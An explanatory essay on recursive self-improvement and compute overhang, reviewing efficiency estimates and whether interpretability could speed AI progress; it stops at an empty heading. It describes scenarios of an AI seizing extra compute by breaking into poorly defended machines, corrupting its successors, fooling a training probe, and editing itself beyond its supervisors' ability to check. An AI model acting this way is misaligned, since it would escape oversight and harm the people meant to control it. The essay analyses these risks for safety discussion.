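# Recursive self-improvement and compute overhang as risks of more efficient AI development

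## Why more efficient AI development could be dangerous

A modern AI system is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training. They feed the system huge quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce the error, using thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a model, and running it, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. Both use compute, or computing power, which is measured in arithmetic operations. Researchers also use compute for experiments, which are smaller trial runs to find out which methods are worth trying at full scale.

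A developer who wants a more capable system can buy more chips or get more out of each chip through better training methods, better data or a better model design. The second approach improves algorithmic efficiency, which refers to how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, a one-week training run would take about a quarter of an hour on the same hardware. Adding chips also requires factories, power stations and a great deal of money, and takes years. Because a better method is only information, a company can use it on every chip it owns almost as soon as the method works.

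Most effects of more efficient AI development are welcome. Cheaper models reach schools, clinics and small firms that couldn't pay for the older ones. Each answer takes less electricity, although total consumption can still rise if low prices attract enough new use. Safety research also benefits. A university group with a fixed grant can train more small models, deliberately induce faults in them and study what went wrong. *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the argument that faster progress might bring technologies in time to save people alive today who would otherwise die. The danger is a side effect of the same savings, which also make it cheaper to use AI to build more AI.

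### Where the idea came from

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry to Alan Turing, who in 1951 described how intelligent computers might improve their own capabilities and expected them to overtake people before long. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

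Good meant this mostly as a hope. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, and he called it the last invention people need ever make. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which Gizmodo has noted is often left out when he is quoted. He didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before or how long each would take to build, and without that information "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object directly that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input holds the process up.

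Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may well have coined it. His main addition was the comparison with reinvestment. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gets a steady income, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares an AI that rewrites its own methods to the second investor. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the issue as a question about rates of return and described three possible outcomes. Improvements might peter out because each one leads to less than the last (a "fizzle"). They might feed ordinary economic growth at a pace that gives people some chance to react ("combustion"). Or each might lead to more than one further improvement, which gives Good's explosion. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion,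 but his framing at least gives sceptics and believers something measurable to disagree about.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has since acquired several meanings. Some writers use it only for AI that does all the work of improving itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon run out. The broad usage seems more helpful because it doesn't assume that the process speeds up, which is disputed.

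Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence as the central question and linked it to hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, he distinguished slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days) takeoffs, and judged a fast or moderate one likely. One reason was "hardware overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Many more systems would then follow the first almost immediately. If the software arrived while hardware was still expensive, the early systems would be expensive and rare.

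Yudkowsky had already used the term "overhang" in a 2008 post. Bostrom added the conclusion that faster hardware progress is probably bad on balance, as *Superintelligence 27* reports, because a bigger overhang leaves less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. Plentiful hardware would also let small projects compete, and he expected those to care less about safety.

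Bostrom's case against abundant hardware applies only partly to efficiency. Like extra hardware, a method that needs fewer chips helps small projects and increases what existing chips can do. But Bostrom also objected that abundant hardware lets people build AI by brute force, with little understanding of how it works. Efficiency that comes from better understanding lessens that concern.

### The argument in five steps

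Without any one author's commitments, the argument runs like this:

1. AI development becomes more efficient, or researchers come to understand better how their systems work.
2. The same chips therefore yield more AI, or better AI.
3. That AI speeds up AI research.
4. Capability rises faster than people can test new systems and adapt to them.
5. Keeping the systems under control becomes harder.

Each step can fail. Efficiency gains (step 1) may dry up as researchers use up the easier ideas. They may also depend on the supply of chips more than the phrase "better use of chips" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically accompanied growth in compute, and that power and capital may limit future growth. Understanding is a less obvious starting point than efficiency. An engineer who knows what each part of a system does can improve those parts deliberately,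 and in principle so could an AI. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) lists transparency and the ability to edit itself among the advantages a digital mind might have. Still, an explanation of why a system works may not show how to make it work better.

Step 2 does not distinguish between more AI and better AI. If a company halves the compute that each copy of a model needs, it can run twice as many copies, but each copy is no more intelligent. Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard takeoff* that four chimpanzees do not make one human. He also said that he wouldn't fear Cyc, a long-running AI project he thought little of, on a computer the size of the Moon. Ord similarly observes that several recent models of an intelligence explosion really describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, because they track how much AI work the available compute can supply while holding each worker's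 intelligence fixed. A very large workforce of moderately good AI researchers could still matter a lot, but this is a different claim from Good's, and a company could just as easily use the saving to cut costs and run the same number of copies.

Step 3 depends on how much of AI research the AI affects. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This is technically a feedback loop, but its effect is too small to notice. The effect would be much larger if the same 10% applied to nearly everything the staff did. Present AI lies somewhere between these cases, and where exactly is in dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,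 argues that models have improved most at tasks like programming, where a machine can check the answer automatically, and that this doesn't carry over to choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed. If he is right, AI could take over most of the coding in a laboratory while human judgement still limited the pace of progress.

Step 4 concerns relative speed. A rapid rise in capability would be less worrying if everything else sped up equally, but Ord thinks AI development would probably outpace safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand what was going on. Each new release would also be a bigger jump from the one before, so the world would lose the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. This seems plausible but far from certain, because an AI that can do research can also do safety research, and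 developers could decide to go slower. Ord lists ways of holding them to that, including a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. How bad it would be to fall behind depends heavily on the timescale. In Bostrom's moderate takeoff, a government has time to hold an inquiry and pass a law, but in his fast takeoff, people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand.

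Ord gives two reasons why a fast self-improvement loop could also weaken control. A single AI with goals its makers didn't intend might deliberately corrupt every later system it helps to build, and a leader a few months ahead of its rivals might get so far ahead that nobody could check it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that people may be in no position to negotiate with a system far more capable than they are. Loss of control isn't inevitable, however. Yudkowsky says in a footnote to his 2013 paper that a very fast takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, since the result depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. If the process began with a better understanding of how the systems work, that understanding should also make it easier to find faults in them.

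Some of the five steps are more speculative than others. Efficiency is already improving, and the same chips yield better models than they used to. AI already helps with AI research to some degree. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that this feedback is growing but is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Steps 4 and 5 are still forecasts, and the case for alarm depends mostly on them.

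### A loop and an overhang

Two different processes could carry the argument from better methods to a dangerous pace, and it's easy to run them together.

Recursive self-improvement could speed up AI development with each generation of models. In a hypothetical example, a company needs twelve months to build a new model, which is good enough at research that its successor takes ten. The successor is better still, so the model after that takes eight. No single round would alarm anybody, but the acceleration builds up over generations. This requires the company to build each generation, and if it stops after the first round, the total speedup is small.

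A compute overhang is existing hardware capacity that better software could put to use, and it doesn't depend on successive generations of AI improving one another. Suppose a company's data centres can run 10,000 copies of an AI programmer, and an engineer finds a way to run each copy on a hundredth of the compute. The company can now run a million copies without buying any chips, even if no AI helped with the discovery. (People also speak of an overhang when the spare compute could train a new model, which is a somewhat different situation.) Muehlhauser and Bostrom had an extreme case in mind, in which computers keep getting cheaper for decades while the right algorithms remain very hard to find. When somebody finds them, copies of the AI spread across the world's hardware until they outnumber people.

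So an overhang can lead straight from step 2 to step 4. If AI never becomes much good at AI research, the loop won't happen, but an overhang could still cause a jump. That jump would end once the spare capacity was in use, whereas a loop could in principle continue for as long as each improvement helps to produce the next.

Yudkowsky worried about the combination of recursive self-improvement and compute overhang. In *Hard takeoff* he pictured an AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then gains 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into badly defended machines or renting them. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code runs on 10,000 times the hardware and is more likely to lead to others. He compared this to a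 pile of uranium, in which the same reaction that dies away in a small pile sustains itself in a larger one. Conversely, if AI researchers discover a more efficient method, it frees capacity on existing chips, and some of that capacity can be used for further research.

A better AI method gets more out of chips that are already in use, and how much more depends on how quickly methods are improving. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raised a good objection to the overhang risk, asking why developers would reach human-level AI on a small amount of hardware without first buying cheap hardware that would help. AI companies have behaved roughly as the commenter expected, so the scenario of a thousand-processor AI surrounded by idle machines now looks dated. But the objection applies only to unused chips, and doesn't address the gains from chips already in use.

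## How the efficiency of AI development is measured and how fast it grows

To track more chips and better methods together, researchers multiply them and call the product effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute here includes only the compute used for training. Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in a base year and 3 when developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability.

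Suppose a company's training compute grows 5x in a year and its efficiency grows 3x. Its effective compute has grown 15x, so its new model should be about as capable as one built with last year's methods and 15 times last year's compute. After two such years, effective compute has grown 225x. If a chip shortage then freezes the company's training compute, effective compute grows only 3x a year through efficiency, or 9x over two years.

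The 5x is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives that growth rate for the models that use the most training compute. OpenAI's total computing power, which also serves its customers, grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The 3x is much harder to estimate, and the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1x to 300x a year.

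### How researchers estimate it

Efficiency can't be observed directly, so researchers compare the compute that went into an old and a new model with the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts their finding that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the training compute, a gain of about 1.7x a year. The 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2 works out at about 2.5x a year.

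One way to estimate how fast AI development becomes more efficient is to pick a score, plot the training compute of every model that reached it against release date, and measure the slope. The estimate can be badly wrong, as a 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, shows with an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for twelve months, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million.

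The method produces these absurd results because so few models are usable. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks (standard tests), so few benchmarks cover a long period. Developers can also train specifically for a popular benchmark, which makes measured efficiency grow faster than usefulness. Most estimates also leave out much of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text (pretraining) in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems, because there is too little public information on how much compute it takes.

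*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted a single statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Many later forecasts used this figure. The paper assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at the same time. Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The Epoch AI essay, whose writer also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this potentially "devastating".

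Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the shortage of long-lived benchmarks by combining many short-lived ones. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed every model and every benchmark on a single scale, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed a simple relation between capability (C) and training compute (F):

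C = k log F + b

One way to estimate efficiency growth is to separate k, how much capability rises with extra compute, from b, the quality of the methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which were used because the members of each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

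That result is very sensitive to k. Using the value of k from the original LLaMA family gives about 5x a year, compared with about 4x for LLaMA 2 and about 20x for LLaMA 3.1. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for the rest of the improvement in the equation. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

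Two other estimates from 2025 show how much the result depends on the method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model and got 3x. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plotted trend lines at fixed levels of capability and got a median of 16x.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly saving in training compute | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | Statistical model | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%, with later data) |
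| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3x | 2–40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, then a statistical model | 6x | 1–50x (across model families) |
| Scher (2025) | Trend lines at fixed capability | 16x median; 20x as his overall guess | 2–200x (80%, for the overall guess) |
| Epoch AI essay (2026) | The writer's judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

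The efficiency of AI development seems to grow several-fold each year, though no single number deserves much confidence. The Epoch AI essay presents it as somewhat reassuring that different methods all point to fast progress. But these methods rely on public data about existing models, so errors in that data could affect several of them at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b offers some support for fast progress, since it took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, yet does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The essay derives a rate of 2–5x a year from models of this kind.

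### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's figure describes how quickly the resources needed to match an earlier capability fall. An intelligence explosion would require better methods to keep raising the capability of the best model, which may happen at a different rate.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If the best existing model took 10^25 operations to train, distillation might produce a nearly equal model with far fewer, but using all 10^25 operations on distillation wouldn't by itself produce a model better than the original.

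Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models for this reason. They still found a faster rate, about 9x a year (range 3–40x), when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Distillation may also explain why trailing companies catch up so quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an Epoch AI finding that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Its explanation is that a follower can collect training data by querying the leader's public service, whereas the leader's training tricks stay inside the company. If so, fast catch-up is weak evidence about how fast the leader can advance. Catch-up speed still matters for how many groups can build a dangerous system and for laws that set thresholds in training compute.

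### Better data or better algorithms

Growth in "algorithmic efficiency" may not come from a steady supply of clever inventions, although the name suggests it does. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At 10x a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that.

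Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the efficiency gain comes from data. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their text and use existing models to generate more of it for the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

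Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 operations each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year, lower than every central estimate in the table. The experiment did not cover synthetic data (text written by other models) or post-training.

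The ratio between data and recipes may not hold for large models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little room and benefits a lot from carefully selected data, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text. They also think better recipes have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible by preventing the failures that used to ruin them, a benefit that a small-scale comparison doesn't measure. Millidge himself sees signs that changes to algorithms now contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, including a new training procedure called Muon and new model designs from DeepSeek and Google.

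If efficiency gains come mainly from better data, it is unclear how far AI that does AI research could extend them. Researchers choose better training text largely by trying a filter, training a small model and checking its score. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Patel and Han, thinks automated researchers could do this well. But they would be filtering a largely fixed supply of human writing. Past some point, further gains would depend on synthetic data, and Patel and Han did not test how much synthetic data could add.

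### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found another reason to doubt that efficiency gains come from a steady supply of inventions. The 2024 paper's estimate of 3x a year compounds to a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to trace that gain to particular changes. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave 7.9x. Published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76x, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

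Much of the efficiency gain came from larger models. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29x less to reach a more demanding one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute budgets of leading models in 2023, switching to an early form of transformer gave a 352x gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text gave another 3.7x, and it also helps more as models grow. The reconstructed total gain was 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

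A company could therefore record rising efficiency relative to the LSTM just by training a bigger transformer every year, without inventing anything. The choice of comparison can even determine whether efficiency appears to grow at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, where the advantage stays at 2x.

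These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the Epoch AI essay criticizes an earlier version of the paper for extending its curves by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better at scale if researchers spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers. And AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Still, the effect is unlikely to vanish altogether, since the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens even within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested.

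In the opening example, progress of 3x a year remained after the chips were frozen. If part of that 3x appeared only because training runs were getting bigger, less than 3x would remain.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much smaller the efficiency gain is when compute stays fixed. A company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10 × 10^25, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3x. To measure the gain relevant to a self-improvement loop on fixed chips, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of compute. Matching this smaller model with the old methods might take 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5x.

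Davidson concludes that the correction is small, because he guesses that companies compare each model with a recent one. Training compute doesn't grow much between such models, whereas a comparison with the LSTM spans a decade of growth. His conclusion seems right if his guess is, but companies haven't published the figures needed to check it, and he asks them to. Even a small correction compounds. With his invented numbers, three rounds of improvement give a 37x gain by the company's method and 16x on fixed chips.

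The Epoch AI essay takes the problem more seriously. Its writer thinks that gains that depend on scale make an explosion driven by software alone less likely, though not impossible. An invention that helps only large models may look useless in a small trial, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have trouble both finding and using it. Better data might avoid this problem if its benefits depend less on scale. However, the writer's own guess of 10x a year is well above the 3x behind many earlier forecasts, and a faster rate by itself makes an explosion more likely.

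### The cost of running a model

Most of the estimates above concern training, but people also often cite the falling price of AI as evidence of algorithmic progress. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, used the price of using openly available models to estimate this progress at about 3x a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training and to a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence. In its view, the fall in running costs is real and comes mostly from distillation, while both training figures are misleading for different reasons.

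A company can therefore make its models much cheaper to use without learning how to train a better one. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that a model it launched in September 2026 completed tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor. With that saving, the same budget pays for about 1.7 times as many tasks. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as a price war, which the article raises as a possibility.

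Company accounts can mislead in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power fell from 251% of its sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company credits better models with making its work more efficient. But most of that fall comes from higher sales. Sales rose about thirtyfold in that time, so spending on computing power must have risen roughly sixfold.

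### Company figures from late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company had previously kept private. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8.

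The improvement has become much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. With only 13 models, an apparent change in slope can arise by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data with no acceleration, they wrongly detected a doubling in the rate 38% of the time on average. A sevenfold change would be much harder to produce by chance.

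The measurement itself may be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces and may not have corrected for this. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Mowshowitz adds that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although post-training made the models far more capable.

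A model predicts better if its developer uses more compute, better methods or both. The score doesn't separate them, so the acceleration, even if it is real, is not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

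Anthropic's evidence is even harder to use. Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that a slide from the company's share offering shows pretraining efficiency curving upward, on an axis with no numbers. Faster progress would fit METR's finding, summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. But the slide adds little to that finding. On an ordinary axis, even steady growth of 3x a year curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, where steady growth makes a straight line, an upward curve would mean that the rate had risen, but the rise could be from 2x to 2.2x or from 3x to 30x. An investor would also need to know which older method Anthropic used for comparison, and at what scale.

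## How a more understandable AI design could speed up capability gains

Better data and larger training runs explain much of the efficiency growth so far, and developers can use both without knowing how their models work inside. As Hobbhahn and Chan observed in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), most advances in capability have come from broad insights combined with trial and error. But each trial costs more as models grow. A researcher who knew what every part of a model did could rule out many changes without testing them, and so make more progress with the same chips.

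Understanding how a model works could help people fix its faults, train it better or design its successor, and researchers have at least a short record of trying. An AI could also use this knowledge to edit itself or the next model with little human help, though the case for this still rests mostly on argument.

### Trained networks and legible designs

A trained network's weights are numbers set by training rather than written by engineers, and they have no labels. A concept may be spread across many of the network's units (its "neurons"), each of which may also help represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Changing a few weights can therefore affect several behaviours at once, and it's hard to predict which.

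In a legible design, people or an AI can read what each part does and deliberately change that part. Well-organised software comes close to this. Suppose a route-planning program has one module that stores the map, one that estimates traffic and one that searches for the quickest trip. A programmer can replace the traffic module and test it separately without changing the map. If a trained network does the same job, its knowledge of roads and traffic may be stored in the same weights. To improve the traffic estimates, a developer would normally train the network on more traffic data and then check whether it had got worse at anything else.

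Interpretability research tries to make trained networks easier to understand, and it has a long way to go. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who signs only as Lucius, thinks researchers probably need to understand language models well enough to write a C program by hand, without training a network, that performs about as well as GPT-2. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the field as only beginning to succeed at understanding circuits, which are groups of parts of a network that carry out a computation together.

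### What people have gained from looking inside

The case that first worried many safety researchers began with a discovery about how language models copy earlier text. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw on previous words when predicting the next one. Researchers at Anthropic found that some attention components, which they named induction heads, find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story introduces "Inspector Marlowe" and the model later reaches the word "Inspector", an induction head makes "Marlowe" a more likely next word.

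*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, points out that this finding inspired a new architecture called H3, published in December 2022. Attention compares every word with every other, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. H3 instead uses a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, and its compute grows roughly in proportion to n log n for a text of n words. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 multiplies the compute for this part of the model by 10,000 with attention, but only by about 170 with H3. Earlier state space models were poor at the kind of copying induction heads do, so H3's designers built their new layer to pass a test of that copying. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3, and its paper also credited the Anthropic research.

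Neither design displaced the transformer. One commenter on the post knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models of the time or kept its benefits as models grew. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that, apart from these two cases, detailed study of particular networks had led to very few capability gains that wouldn't have happened anyway. Even H3's designers, who acknowledged Anthropic's help in their paper, might have had the idea without it.

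This record is only mildly reassuring. Most new architectures fail, whatever inspired them, so a couple of disappointments are weak evidence about the next attempt. The same commenter accepted that a single success could have a very large effect.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks interpretability research has already led to many improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat previous results on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. More recently, researchers improved image models by adding register tokens, which are blank slots where a model can keep intermediate results. Potts also lists two model designs, H3 and the later BASED.

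Potts's most important example may be how transformers represent word order. Early transformers labelled each word with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the limitations of these labels and of what models learned from them, then devised schemes that worked better at scale. The new schemes helped make it possible for current models to handle very long documents. Potts thinks that building bigger models with the old labels would not have been enough.

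Potts counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense", and the disagreement depends heavily on how broadly the term is defined. Interpretability has clearly made AI development more efficient if it includes any careful study of how networks learn and behave. There is much less evidence that working out the computations inside a particular trained model has done so. One of the largest efficiency gains in recent years came from a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. DeepMind's researchers found the rule by comparing many training runs, and didn't need to know what was going on inside the models.

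Goodfire hopes to make the narrower kind of interpretability useful during training. It starts from the idea that a network learns everything its data implies, including things the developer doesn't want. In the essay's example, a model trained on mathematics problems solved in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each proposed change to the weights into components, uses automated tools to label them in plain language, and tries to keep those for mathematics and discard those for pirate speech.

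Simply deleting the pirate components fails because, as training continues, the network learns to represent the same habit another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem. It also reports using a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to find invented facts and reward the model for avoiding them. A model can learn to fool a probe used in its training, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy. It says that invented facts became less common, that the method kept working over billions of tokens (pieces of text) of training, and that the probe could still detect invented facts in the trained model.

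These are a company's claims about its own product, and they concern reliability more than efficiency. A model that invents fewer facts is more useful, but its successor isn't necessarily cheaper to train. The argument for efficiency is that an expert's written comment contains far more information than a single score, and conventional training discards most of it. If interpretability could turn comments directly into changes in the right parts of a network, developers would need fewer examples. The tools also use compute, so they would have to save more than they use. Goodfire forecasts "a dramatically better return to scale" but admits that its present techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

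The company says it is not writing networks by hand or pursuing recursive self-improvement. That may be true, but other developers could use a published method for any purpose.

### Could an AI edit itself?

An AI that improved itself by reading its own design would first need an accurate description of what its parts do. OpenAI took a small step toward this in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Explaining single neurons is far easier than explaining how millions of them work together, and a model studying itself would have to explain a network as large as its own. Still, Goodfire expects AI agents to become very good at interpretability.

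A system may be able to understand something as complicated as itself by studying it one section at a time, as a program does with a file larger than its working memory. A company can also divide the job among thousands of copies of a model. Entanglement is a more serious obstacle than size. If the role of each part depends on many others, studying the network section by section gives a misleading picture. Potts describes sceptics who think that accurate explanations of complex systems must be too complex for people to use. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding.

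Even if the sceptics are right about people, an AI might be able to work with an explanation that is useless to a human engineer because it runs to a million pages. The AI would then understand a network that its supervisors could not. This is probably the most dangerous version of the scenario, since the AI could make deliberate changes that nobody else could check.

To speed up capability gains, a correct explanation of a model also has to reveal a way to improve it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worked out the unusual method a small network had developed for a form of addition. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that he'd be surprised if work like this directly helped anyone build more capable models. But Lucius argues that current architectures came mostly from poorly informed guesswork and are probably far from the best that existing chips and data allow. If so, an AI that understood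 its own workings might find much waste to remove.

The AI would then need permission to change its own weights or its successor's training, and enough compute to test the results. Developers could refuse both, but might be reluctant to if the first few changes worked well and competitors were allowing the same thing. Technical failure seems at least as likely, since an edit to one behaviour can damage others, and Goodfire's pirate example shows that further training can undo an edit.

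Rewriting the network in a readable form before editing it could get around entanglement, but readable versions usually perform worse. Stephen Casper, another researcher whose views appear in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, lists several techniques that make networks easier to interpret, such as dividing them into modules or forcing information through narrow bottlenecks. These techniques tend to harm performance, although he notes exceptions, including some architectures.

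Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readable version of a network needs ten times as much compute as the original to do the same work, and that each round of editing cuts this requirement by a third. After five rounds, the readable version would still need about 1.3 times as much compute as the original. It would become more efficient than the original in the sixth round, but only if nobody had improved the original in the meantime. An AI would do better to take ideas from the readable version and train an ordinary network that used them.

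For self-editing to become a loop, each new system must be better at editing and at least as easy to understand. If the new system is another trained network, much of the interpretation has to be redone. A related problem, which Goodfire lists as unsolved, is that the roles of a network's parts shift during training, so an accurate description may soon be out of date.

An AI that could meet all these conditions would be a powerful engineer, but AI can also speed up AI research without meeting them. It can propose changes, train models and compare scores, just as human researchers do. A more understandable design could speed up a self-improvement loop but isn't necessary for one.

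### Should researchers publish what they find?

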